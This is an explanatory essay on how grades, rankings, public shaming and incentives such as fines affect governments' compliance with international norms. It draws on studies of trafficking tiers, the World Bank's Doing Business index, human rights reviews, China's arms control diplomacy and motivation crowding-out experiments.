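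## Rankings and public shaming: measured effects and backlash

A treaty signature reveals little about how a government behaves. Grades and public criticism direct attention to its conduct instead.

### How a grade puts pressure on officials

A grade summarizes a long report, so a journalist can compare a country in seconds with other countries or with its own grade from last year. An interior minister with a poor grade knows that voters, investors and other interior ministers can all see it. The grader issues new grades every year, which gives ministers a reason to protect a good grade and a deadline for improving a bad one.

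Public shaming, in which outsiders condemn a particular government, also creates an audience and pressure to respond. But it happens irregularly and makes governments harder to compare, so the one condemned can more easily complain that its critics have singled it out.

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, describe how a grade can change policy when campaigners at home use it against the government, when the responsible minister loses face among colleagues, or when investors or donors act on it. The fear of losing investors is material pressure even if the grader has no money of its own, so evidence that a grade changed a policy doesn't show that the government acted out of concern for its status.

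### Grades for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The share of countries that had made trafficking a crime rose from less than a tenth when the grading began to roughly 70 percent about a decade later.

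Kelley and Simmons used event-history analysis to test whether the grades contributed to this. They followed up to 160 countries between 2000 and 2011 and recorded when each outlawed all forms of trafficking. They controlled for civil liberties, women's share of parliamentary seats, ratification of the United Nations trafficking protocol and how many countries in the region already had such a law. In any given year, countries in the American report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalize trafficking as countries outside it.

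If 4 percent of the countries outside the report pass a law each year, the lower estimate implies a rate of about 14 percent for countries inside it. After five years, about 18 percent of the countries outside the report and 54 percent of those inside it would have a law.

The effect also depended on the grade.

| Grade the year before | Yearly chance of criminalizing, relative to countries outside the report |
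|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

A country's first fall to the watch list or below had no clear effect the next year, but it roughly doubled the chance of a new law by the third year. This delay is plausible because legislation takes time.

Until 2009 the State Department included a country in the report only if it had reliable evidence of at least 100 trafficking cases there, so the countries outside the report often had little known trafficking and perhaps little reason to legislate. Comparing grades within the report avoids this problem. Countries on the watch list were about two and a half times as likely to pass a law as those on Tier 2. The governments with bad grades also tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to reform.

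A bigger limitation is that the study measures laws, not trafficking. Kelley and Simmons point out that a law often makes enforcement possible, but a government that wants a better grade may stop once it has passed one.

### Was it status or aid?

A country with a bad trafficking grade could also lose American aid. The United States has rarely imposed this penalty, but the threat of it may still have put material pressure on governments, since those that complied would have avoided it.

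The aid figures are better evidence. Aid alone had little effect on whether a country criminalized trafficking, while countries included in the report were more likely to criminalize it, even if they received no American aid. Countries that passed a law did not get more aid afterwards. Kelley and Simmons found weak signs that the grades made aid more effective, and similar tests using trade with the United States did not change the main result. A government might still have feared a penalty these figures don't measure, such as American opposition to a World Bank loan.

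Statements from the graded countries suggest both motives. After Honduras received a Tier 2 grade in 2004, a Honduran newspaper mentioned the possible loss of American cooperation but also called reform a "legal and moral obligation". When Pakistan moved off the watch list, its interior ministry said the upgrade had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world" and credited the minister by name.

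### The World Bank's business ranking

The Ease of Doing Business index ranked countries by how quickly and cheaply a firm could deal with regulations. The World Bank began publishing the underlying data in the early 2000s and ranked all the countries it covered from 2006. Business regulation carries much less moral weight than trafficking. Trade unions objected that the index rewarded deregulation without counting the harm to workers.

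*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons 2019) tested whether reform sped up in 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, it found small drops in the number of procedures for starting a business (about 2 percent) and in the cost (about 5 percent), though neither estimate was very precise. Waiting time and minimum capital showed no clear break from the trend. The Bank had introduced the ranking gradually, publishing a list of the best and worst performers the year before, so a sharp break was unlikely even if the ranking mattered.

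The governments' behaviour is more convincing evidence. More than 50 set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. Governments that were keen on reform may have been more likely to form committees. But countries with committees also gained about twice as many places per reform (1.03, against 0.55), which suggests that they chose reforms the index would reward.

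Doshi and colleagues also asked 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed emerging economy. All saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest received no ranking.

The investors who saw the rank of 130 were about 1.1 points less willing to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw 30, and about one point less willing than those who saw no rank. The rank of 30 did not clearly raise willingness compared with no rank. Investors making real decisions know far more than five facts about a country, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller. But officials have some reason to fear that a bad rank will put investors off.

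Material pressure therefore explains more of the response here than it does for trafficking, though status mattered too. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia demanded a place in the top ten by 2010 and said that no other Middle Eastern country should have a better investment climate. In a separate experiment, Indians who heard that China ranked highly cared more about India's own rank.

### Chasing the score

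Narendra Modi made raising India's place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking a central promise of his government. Officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and India later rose thirty places in a single year to enter the top hundred. His opponent Rahul Gandhi replied that Modi should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

Gandhi's question was a good one, because the index mostly measured formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked countries.

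Governments could also try to influence the organization that ranked them. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought his accusation was probably wrong but that the numbers still weren't credible.

Two years later the Bank suspended the index after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that Bank staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had changed China's data in the 2018 edition, raising the country from 85th place to 78th. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's rank, and the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase at the time. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's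 chief executive, denied wrongdoing. The Bank abolished the ranking that month.

Businesses in China faced the same rules at 78th place as they would have at 85th. The scandal shows that a score can become valuable enough for people to alter it without changing the conduct it is supposed to measure. This temptation should increase as more money and prestige depend on the score. Safety scorecards for AI companies could face the same problem.

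### Does shaming reduce abuse?

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, studied public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted criticism by Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at how political rights (such as fair elections) and political terror (including killings, torture and disappearances) changed in the following years.

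Governments often improved political rights after criticism, but they rarely reduced terror, and some kinds of terror increased. For each additional source that criticized a country, its torture score was 0.047 points worse the next year on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country that all three sources criticized would score about 0.14 points worse. The improvement in political rights was also modest, and in the simplest models it was too small to distinguish from zero. Criticism worked no better on democracies or on countries that had ratified the relevant treaties.

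Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A president can call an election more easily than he can control every police station. Some leaders may also use terror to cancel out the concessions they make. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe held an election, and his supporters beat and tortured opponents until his main rival withdrew.

Criticism may not have caused the increase in terror. Critics tend to target governments whose conduct is already getting worse, and she warns that her correction for this was weak for terror. Publicity may also have led the State Department, whose reports supplied the terror scores, to notice more of the abuses in the criticized countries.

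Later research found conditions under which shaming helps. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study by Amanda Murdie and David Davis that used Reuters news reports on human rights organizations and covered roughly 130 states. They found that shaming alone did little, but that governments improved when such organizations were also active inside the country or when other outsiders joined the criticism.

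*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) deals better with the selection problem. Since 2008 every UN member has gone through the Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments question its delegates about human rights for three and a half hours and make about 150 recommendations on average. The UN Human Rights Council drew lots to set the order, so countries reviewed early did not have systematically worse human rights records than those reviewed later.

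The review led governments to release more political prisoners and prosecute more officials for past abuses. It also led them to create fewer truth commissions, which might have uncovered embarrassing evidence. Schmidt found no effect on abuse itself. The changes were most likely where courts placed few limits on the executive, because leaders there could act quickly.

This is the best evidence that international criticism can cause concrete changes without causing a backlash. But the review is scheduled, fairly polite and the same for every state, and a hostile campaign against one government could still backfire.

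### Friends and rivals

In these reviews, governments are more lenient toward their strategic partners. But when they do criticize a partner, it accepts their recommendations more often than substantially identical ones from other states.

The political scientist Rochelle Terman, who wrote *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), explains this by arguing that leaders criticize friends only when they care about the norm, but criticize rivals regardless, according to UChicago News' *When does shaming work*. Suppose a friend would criticize a serious abuse 50 percent of the time and a trivial one 5 percent of the time, while a rival would do so 95 and 90 percent of the time. A listener who first thought the abuse was equally likely to be serious or trivial should be 91 percent sure it was serious after hearing the friend's criticism, but only 51 percent sure after hearing the rival's.

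Allies also have more to withhold, so a government may accept an ally's advice partly to protect the trade or military support it gets from that ally. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so the results from the UN reviews show that governments are more likely to accept recommendations from allies, but not that they are more likely to carry them out.

### Why rivals keep shaming each other

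Critics can benefit even when the target ignores them. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. As Terman recounts in Public Seminar, some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing. Neither proposal seems to have been meant to change the other government's mind.

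Some of the rewards for shaming another country are domestic. In an experiment with more than 3,600 American adults, *Public Opinion Cost and Benefit of International Shaming and Abstention* found that shaming another country raised approval of the government's foreign policy among people who favour an active role abroad. Critics can also gain in other countries. *Champions and pariahs*, another American experiment, found that when one foreign country criticized another, the criticism hurt the target's reputation, improved the critic's and slightly strengthened support for the norm. Shaming might therefore help a norm spread even if the target never changes.

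The target's leaders may gain as well. President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014 after President Obama threatened consequences. Keen's (2025) review of Terman's book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, repeats her quotation from the Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda, who said the public threat was "the very reason" Museveni signed. That is one observer's judgement, and Museveni may have signed anyway because the law was popular. Terman also argues that global condemnation of stoning led Iranian officials to defend the practice as essential to their religious authenticity and independence.

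In Snyder's (2019) view, the evidence for shaming is mixed and the theory behind it is even weaker. He argues that people tend to hear criticism from outsiders as contempt for their group and respond with anger, which local leaders can use to recruit supporters. A leader whose supporters despise the critics may therefore gain more status at home by defying them.

### How citizens respond

Survey experiments test whether citizens rally behind a criticized government by telling some people about foreign criticism and comparing their opinions with those of people who weren't told. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) cites some experiments in which people became more critical of their government, and other experiments, from China to Israel, in which they became more supportive. Terman found that criticism of the United States made Americans less willing to mobilize for human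 rights, although they generally approved of such criticism when it targeted other countries.

One weakness of these experiments is that participants have to read what the researcher assigns. Gruffydd-Jones therefore first asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read American criticism of their government's early response to COVID-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it. Reading it had little effect on those who would have chosen it. Among those who would have avoided it, reading it increased support for the government and for China in general, but barely changed their opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic.

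Suppose 30 percent of citizens would choose to read the criticism and would be unaffected by it, while reading it would raise support for the government by 10 percentage points among everyone else. An ordinary experiment would measure an average backlash of 7 points. But if only the willing readers saw the criticism, there would be no backlash. A government that controls the media can choose between these outcomes by censoring the story or putting it on every front page. Many of the backlashes researchers have measured may therefore occur only when the target government wants them to.

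*Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* tested nationally representative samples in Brazil. People strongly attached to their country were more likely to reject foreign criticism of its climate policy, but even they showed little support for virulent defiance. The source of the criticism made no difference, so friendly governments may not have the same advantage with the public that they have with diplomats.

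Governments can also respond to criticism by attacking the critic's motives. *Race, shaming, and international human rights* (2024) found that accusing critics of racism partly offset the damage from the criticism. In the control group, nearly 60 percent agreed that an Amnesty International report calling Israel an apartheid state was antisemitic. Explicit anti-racist language in the criticism made people less likely to see it as biased.

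Defiance may not hurt a leader much abroad either, at least in friendly countries. In survey experiments on Americans, *Does defiance work* found that support for Japan increased when it rejected human rights criticism, and that the effect depended on the criticized country's relationship with the United States.

### When defiance pays

Whether a leader can gain from defiance probably depends on how widely people at home accept the norm. Hardly any politician could win votes by defending human trafficking, so governments that received a bad grade could say little except that they would improve. Museveni could defend his law as an expression of Ugandan values because many Ugandans agreed with it. Foreign criticism can draw attention to a norm in either case, but where people reject the norm, that attention may help the leader who defies it.

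The results also depend on what governments are asked to do. The trafficking grades put pressure on governments to pass a law, which they can do without controlling every police officer. Shaming has also worked best for things leaders can do themselves, such as releasing a prisoner or holding an election. Torture often continues where leaders can't stop it, or where they depend on it to stay in power and so have little reason to give in to criticism, even from a friendly government.

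## How to tell which pathway changed a state's conduct

A government that frees a political prisoner after foreign criticism may be protecting its aid. Its officials may also have decided that the imprisonment was wrong, or they may dislike being grouped with other governments that hold political prisoners. All three explanations predict the same release, so counting more releases can't show which is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

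### Agreements that change nothing

The government may also have acted without any outside influence. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties ask for little that their members would not have done anyway.

Suppose 100 governments can sign a promise not to restrict payments for imports. Fifty do not plan to restrict payments, and 40 of those sign. The other fifty plan to restrict them, and only five of those sign. Then 40 of the 45 signatories (89 percent) do not restrict payments, compared with 10 of the 55 others (18 percent), even though the promise has not changed any government's decision.

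Researchers have argued over almost exactly this case. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can commit under Article VIII of its founding agreement not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made the commitment were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF had advised governments to commit only when they were unlikely to need restrictions. Once she allowed for unmeasured reasons for signing, little of the effect remained. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They compared signatories with similar governments that had not signed, and still found an effect. But they could match governments only on recorded information, which leaves out a finance minister's private plans. Von Stein tried to allow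 for such plans, but had to make strong assumptions about them. Selection probably explains some of the gap between signatories and other governments, but the dispute doesn't show how much.

Selection can also hide sincere support for a norm, so a researcher can't assume that every state that hasn't ratified a treaty opposes its norm. *Acculturation and the Acceptance of the Genocide Convention* (Smith, 2013) explains that Simmons calls states "false negatives" when they value what a treaty says but don't ratify it. Such states may fear that judges will read the treaty too broadly, or they may not want to rewrite their criminal law.

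### What each pathway predicts

The pathways differ more in what should surround the act than in the act itself.

| Evidence | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation | No outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty or reward ends | Conduct slips back | Conduct continues | Conduct continues while peers keep to the norm | Conduct continues |
| Practice out of public view | Matches only where inspectors can check | Matches, as far as officials control it | Often lags behind the visible part | Matches |
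| Reasons officials give one another | Losses and gains | The merits of the norm | What similar countries do, and how staying out would look | Current policy already complies |
| Timing | Follows threats, deadlines and offers | Follows new evidence or contact with persuaders | Follows adoption by peers | Follows events at home |
| A new audience | Matters if it can pay or punish | Matters little | Matters if officials want its approval | Matters little |

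Any one row can mislead. A law may stay in force after the reward that produced it ends, just because repealing it is a nuisance. Officials also choose arguments that will move their colleagues, so a foreign minister who is sure that torture is wrong may talk to the treasury only about exports. Timing was the most useful row for Kelley's European cases, where concessions came just before EU reports and summits, but threats and peer pressure often come at the same time, which makes them hard to separate by timing.

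A government's conduct is more informative when several pressures have been removed at once. If it keeps to a norm after its allies have stopped paying it to comply and its neighbours have dropped the norm, the likely explanations are that it came to believe in the norm or that it never wanted to do anything else. Its conduct before it first encountered the norm can help to distinguish between the two.

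### What an empty promise can prove

Decoupling counts against persuasion because officials who believed in a norm would try to apply it even where nobody was looking. Goodman and Jinks suggest that decoupling may be "acculturation's footprint".

Coercion and persuasion can also produce promises that a state doesn't keep. An aid donor that checks only whether a country has signed a treaty will get a signature and nothing else. A president may be sincerely persuaded that torture should end, but a promise to end it will be empty if the president doesn't control the police.

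Suppose a researcher begins by thinking the three pathways equally likely. The researcher expects to find an empty promise in 20 percent of persuasion cases, and in 60 percent of cases each for material pressure and acculturation. If the researcher then finds one, the probability of persuasion falls from 33 percent to 14 percent, and the other two rise to 43 percent each. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to look at who was offering what, and to whom the officials were comparing themselves.

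### China joins the arms control talks

Johnston chose China for *Social States* because it looked like a hard case. Its leaders had a strong tradition of power politics, it was new to international security institutions, and it could expect to become a great power whose freedom those institutions would restrict. He interviewed more than 120 people, including Chinese officials and foreign practitioners who had dealt with them, and sorted China's growing cooperation into his three processes.

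Mimicking explains how China's participation began. When China entered the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its diplomats didn't know how it worked, so they copied other delegations. They learned to write working papers and to replace speeches of denunciation with technical argument. This required staff, and the foreign ministry developed a group of arms control specialists. As the talks became more frequent and more complicated, these specialists gained influence over the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. By then many officials' careers depended on China staying in the talks, so copying had created an interest that would keep China there whether or not any of them had changed their minds about disarmament.

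Johnston attributes China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to social influence. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in test data, and the Chinese army wanted to complete its programme. But China's tests between 1993 and 1996 drew condemnation, including from non-Western states, and Chinese negotiators looked for compromises that would protect China's image as a "responsible" great power. Johnston also attributes China's acceptance of stricter landmine standards in 1996 to social influence, though the army was making money from selling mines.

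The criticism from non-Western states is the best part of this evidence, because most of those states had little to withhold from China. The dates are harder to interpret. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, negotiations began in January 1994 and ended in August 1996, and China signed on 24 September, second only to the United States. It had kept testing until that July. Shame may have led China to stop without determining when it stopped. Realists, who explain state conduct by power and security, would say that the army ran the tests it most needed and China then gave up further tests it could do without. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion piece, takes roughly this view and assumes that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend testing. It also mentions commentators who pointed to Japan's partial suspension of aid, which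 would be material pressure.

Later events don't show which of these readings is right. *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) reported that no signatory had tested since signing, but a state that no longer needed to test would behave the same way. China had still not ratified the treaty by October 2025 (RNA Media, *1996 Moratorium*, 2025). The United States hasn't ratified it either, so China isn't isolated by staying out of full membership and has no American commitment to match.

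India complicates the status explanation. It had campaigned for a test ban for years, then became the test ban treaty's most outspoken opponent after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, including China but not India. *Beyond Carrots and Sticks* argues that material interests can't explain India's reversal and points to its status ambitions and this double standard. If so, the desire for status led China to sign and India to refuse, because signing confirmed China's place in the top rank and India's place below it. A researcher therefore can't predict what a status-seeking government will do without knowing how it sees its own rank. Realists also have a simpler explanation, that India refused because it wanted to test nuclear weapons, which it did in 1998.

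Johnston discusses two occasions when pressure on China failed. China refused to join the landmine ban, and it resisted criticism of its human rights record. On landmines, acculturation theory and realism again predict the same thing. Acculturation theory can explain the refusal by the fact that other states also stayed outside the treaty, and realism can explain it by the Chinese army's uses for mines.

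Johnston's case for persuasion is China's participation in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue organized by Southeast Asian states. He argues that the forum itself convinced Chinese officials that states in their region could avoid a contest in which each looks out only for itself. David Ambrosetti, who reviewed Johnston's book in 2010, finds this the weakest part because it relies on official speeches and media coverage. Chinese leaders who wanted to reduce American influence in Asia would also have praised a regional forum and its cooperative principles, and Ambrosetti thinks Johnston struggles to rule out this explanation.

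Ambrosetti also doubts that anyone can separate concern for reputation from concern for power as cleanly as Johnston tries to, because officials can often use a good reputation to obtain resources. Different parts of a government may also be addressing different audiences. Johnston includes China's missile firings toward Taiwan when he weighs whether China was trying to conciliate or provoke the United States. Ambrosetti replies that other parts of the military or government may have been responsible for the firings, perhaps for a domestic audience, in which case they reveal little about the test ban.

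The interviews can't resolve this. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012) notes that they took place between 1996 and 2001 and were all anonymous, so other researchers can't go back to the same people. Johnston also acknowledges how secretive China is about security policy. Diplomats may be inclined to remember that diplomacy and image mattered, while a general who lost a test series might give a different account. Johnston makes a good case that image mattered to the negotiators, but it is less clear that image was why the leaders overruled the army.

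### Britain's files

Britain's slow acceptance of the Genocide Convention is easier to study because historians can read what officials wrote to each other. But the scholars who have used Simpson's history disagree about what it shows.

Alvarez notes that supporters of almost any theory could use Britain's ratification of the Genocide Convention as evidence. A persuasion theorist can cite the Jewish organizations that lobbied for it. A realist can reply that the treaty has hardly mattered. After ratification, Britain received one relevant extradition request, for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and the genocide charges were eventually dropped. Alvarez also notes that the lawyers objected to the convention's precision because it left Britain too little room to refuse extradition.

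Goodman and Jinks point to expressions of embarrassment, such as a 1948 Home Office minute that called the government's negative position "dangerously near unsupportable". They also cite Shawcross's telegram about voting with the Slav states, but he went on to make a point about propaganda. He thought the Slav states' stance was an excellent argument for the British thesis that their system was backward, and he didn't want to waste it. His reasoning could reflect pride in belonging to the civilized camp or a Cold War calculation.

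Their reading would be hard to test even with better files. They say global pressures also strengthened the opposition to joining, because officials cited Britain's extradition agreements and Fitzmaurice thought reservations of this kind were contrary to treaty law. If norms explain both the support for joining and the opposition to it, it is hard to imagine a document that would count against the theory. To make it testable, they would have to specify in advance which group officials were comparing themselves with and what that group expected.

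Smith comes closer to such a test by comparing Britain with Ireland and the United States. No foreign government or international organization pressed any of the three to join, which makes foreign coercion and foreign persuasion unlikely. She then sorts the domestic arguments into those based on damage to the country's reputation, those based on conviction, and those based on discomfort at differing from other democracies (acculturation). She finds all three in Britain, with acculturation the most evident. In the 1969 debate the minister responsible, Elystan Morgan, told Parliament that 73 countries had accepted the convention, and named Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden as no less liberal than Britain.

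Her list of ratification dates fits this explanation less well. Of the 19 other western democracies on it, 13 had joined by the end of 1959, and only one more, the Netherlands, joined before Britain did in January 1970. If officials were responding to the number of their peers inside the treaty, the pressure was nearly as strong in 1960 as ten years later, yet in March 1962 a cabinet committee decided against joining. The important change was the election of 1964. Harold Wilson had promised accession during the campaign, once in answer to questions from the *Jewish Chronicle*, and had earlier linked the convention to a revival of Nazi ideas in Britain. He may have been seeking votes, acting on conviction, or both. Smith can reply that staying out had come to mean something different, even with almost the same number of peers inside, because awareness of the Holocaust was growing and the United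 Nations had declared 1968 a human rights year. That is plausible, but much harder to measure than how many peers had joined.

Arguments are also hard to sort, because the same statement can fit more than one pathway. Morgan said the law would prove that Britain condemned genocide "as a civilised nation and a firm defender of human rights". That statement could express a belief about genocide, a belief about what kind of country Britain was, or a wish for others to see it that way. Smith treats consistency with national values as a sign of conviction, but another researcher could reasonably call it identification and count it as acculturation.

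Ireland is the clearer case. Almost nobody there lobbied for the convention, and officials didn't mention damage to the country's reputation abroad. The foreign ministry complained that Ireland would be nearly alone in the European Community, which it was about to join, in not being a party. Parliament passed the necessary law in 1973, the year Ireland entered. That timing fits acculturation, in which a state adopts the policies of its new peers, although the government had approved drafting the law in 1968 and didn't complete accession until 1976.

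### The evidence researchers rarely have

To identify a pathway reliably, a researcher would need confidential records from before, during and after the decision, including those from the ministries that opposed it. Diplomats' files alone will exaggerate the importance of what foreigners think. The researcher would also want to study a period when the penalties disappeared but the audience stayed, or the reverse, and a similar government that never faced the penalties or the audience.

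Archives usually open decades later, if at all, and one pressure seldom disappears while the others remain. Even random assignment only partly solves the problem. The lottery in Schmidt's study of UN reviews couldn't show whether governments released prisoners for fear of losing aid or of losing face, because every review exposed them to both risks. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the penalty and the audience independently. They can do this with survey respondents, but it is hardly possible with interior ministers.

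Good documents can also mislead about what a state will do. In September 1950 Ireland's justice department set an unusually clear threshold for conforming when it wrote that its minister opposed joining the Genocide Convention until Ireland was "the only country not ratifying or acceding to it". The foreign ministry and a new prime minister later overruled the department, and Ireland joined in 1976, while Luxembourg, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States were still outside.

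## When incentives weaken commitment, and when they strengthen it

Governments and campaigners usually apply several kinds of pressure at once and expect the effects to add up. Risse's account of human rights change relies on this assumption, since it holds that losing aid forces a government to start arguing and that the arguing then improves its conduct. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, call the assumption "empirically suspect". They want researchers to study how one mechanism can weaken another and whether their order matters. The most obvious problem they have in mind is open defiance like Museveni's, but a penalty might also weaken an official's commitment without the official noticing. Most of the evidence for this less visible effect comes from experiments on individuals.

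### How a small fine can lower compliance

People often do the right thing when nobody pays them to. Their total willingness to do it is

*W* = *v* + *s*

Here *v* is inner willingness, which may come from conscience, pride or affection, and *s* is the size of any payment for acting or fine for not acting. Economists have usually assumed that *v* stays the same when *s* changes, so every incentive helps at least a little. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, let it change once there is an incentive:

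*v* = *v*₀(1 + *c* + *ms*)

*v*₀ is inner willingness before anyone offers an incentive. *c* is the proportional change from having any incentive, however small, and *m* is the further change for each unit of incentive. Negative values of *c* and *m* mean the incentive weakens inner willingness (crowding out), and positive values mean the incentive strengthens it (crowding in).

Suppose a rule requires 100 fishing captains to throw back undersized fish. The cost of doing so varies among captains, spread evenly from 0 to 20 points. Every captain has an inner willingness of 10 points, so the 50 with the lowest costs throw the fish back. The port then introduces a fine, and captains start thinking about the fine instead of the future of the fishery. Their inner willingness falls by 60 percent, to 4 points, whatever the size of the fine (*c* is −0.6 and *m* is zero).

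| Fine | Inner willingness | Total willingness | Captains who comply | Captains who would comply without crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 points | 4 | 7 | 35 | 65 |
| 12 points | 4 | 16 | 80 | 100 |

Any fine below 6 points does more harm than good. The fine of 12 raises compliance but also crowds out the captains' inner willingness, so higher compliance doesn't show that their willingness is intact. If the port later drops the fine and the captains' old attitude doesn't return, only 20 of them will comply.

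An experiment by the economists Irlenbusch and Ruchala shows the same pattern with real money. They let 192 German students contribute to a common fund, sometimes with a bonus for the highest contributor. The rules made it possible to calculate how much purely selfish students would give.

| Bonus | Selfish contribution | Actual average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Small | 30 | 38 | 8 |
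| Large | 50 | 53 | 3 |

The large bonus increased contributions a lot, but with it the students gave hardly more than selfish people would have. The formula also implies that incentives can't reduce inner willingness in people who have none. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments in which crowding out was indeed stronger among people who cared more to begin with.

### Why an incentive can backfire

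An incentive can make a duty seem like something people can pay to avoid. A fishing captain who has paid a fine for keeping undersized fish may feel that he has bought the right to keep them.

People may also dislike feeling controlled, even by a reward. In one experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after the experimenters gave them a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less often.

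Incentives also reveal what the person offering them thinks. In a German experiment, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less than they demanded. Trustees returned 22 percent of what they could have kept when the investor threatened them, and 60 percent when the investor had chosen not to. The threat reduced returns most when the investor demanded most of the gains, and made little difference when the demand left the trustee at least half. Trustees seem to have objected to greed more than to the fine, although a selfish trustee would also choose the fine if meeting the demand cost more.

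Finally, a reward makes it harder to show good faith, because observers can conclude that the person acted for the money. Small stipends led American volunteer firefighters who cared little about their image to turn out more often, but had no clear effect on those who cared a lot.

### The day-care fine

The best-known experiment on crowding out may not show crowding out. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

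| Late arrivals per centre per week | Four weeks before | Twelve weeks with the fine | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a favour and started seeing it as a service with a price. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not require parents' moral views to change. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents did not know whether a centre might expel a child for it. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, a mild sanction can embolden a government by showing how little it has to fear, and a low maximum fine can do the same to an AI company.

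Other researchers later presented the day-care scenario to online survey respondents and got the opposite result. Respondents said they would be late less often under the fine, and they returned to their earlier answers when it ended. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than real parents' behaviour, but the original study covered only ten centres in one city, which is limited support for a theory.

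### How common is crowding out?

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51 percent said yes, but only 25 percent did when the question included compensation, and the amount made no difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also mentions a second survey of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41 to 27 percent. The compensation was hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by refusing it.

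Psychologists have mostly studied rewards for tasks that people enjoy. In a typical experiment, people work on a puzzle, some of them for a reward, and are then left alone to see whether they carry on. *A Meta-analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part reduced this voluntary activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. An effect of 0.40 means that about two-thirds of unrewarded people carried on more than the average rewarded person did. Praise increased voluntary activity by 0.33. Other psychologists have pooled much of the same research and concluded that rewards generally do little harm. Even if rewards do make people enjoy a task less, this may matter little for inspection reports, since few officials file them for enjoyment.

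Repeated experiments suggest that crowding out is real but often small. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated a well-known experiment four times, with 476 participants, in which one player can force another to hand over a minimum amount. Contrary to the original result, people resented the control but usually not enough to cancel its benefit. However, a 2024 replication confirmed the finding of Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, that offering donors a thank-you gift can make them less likely to give.

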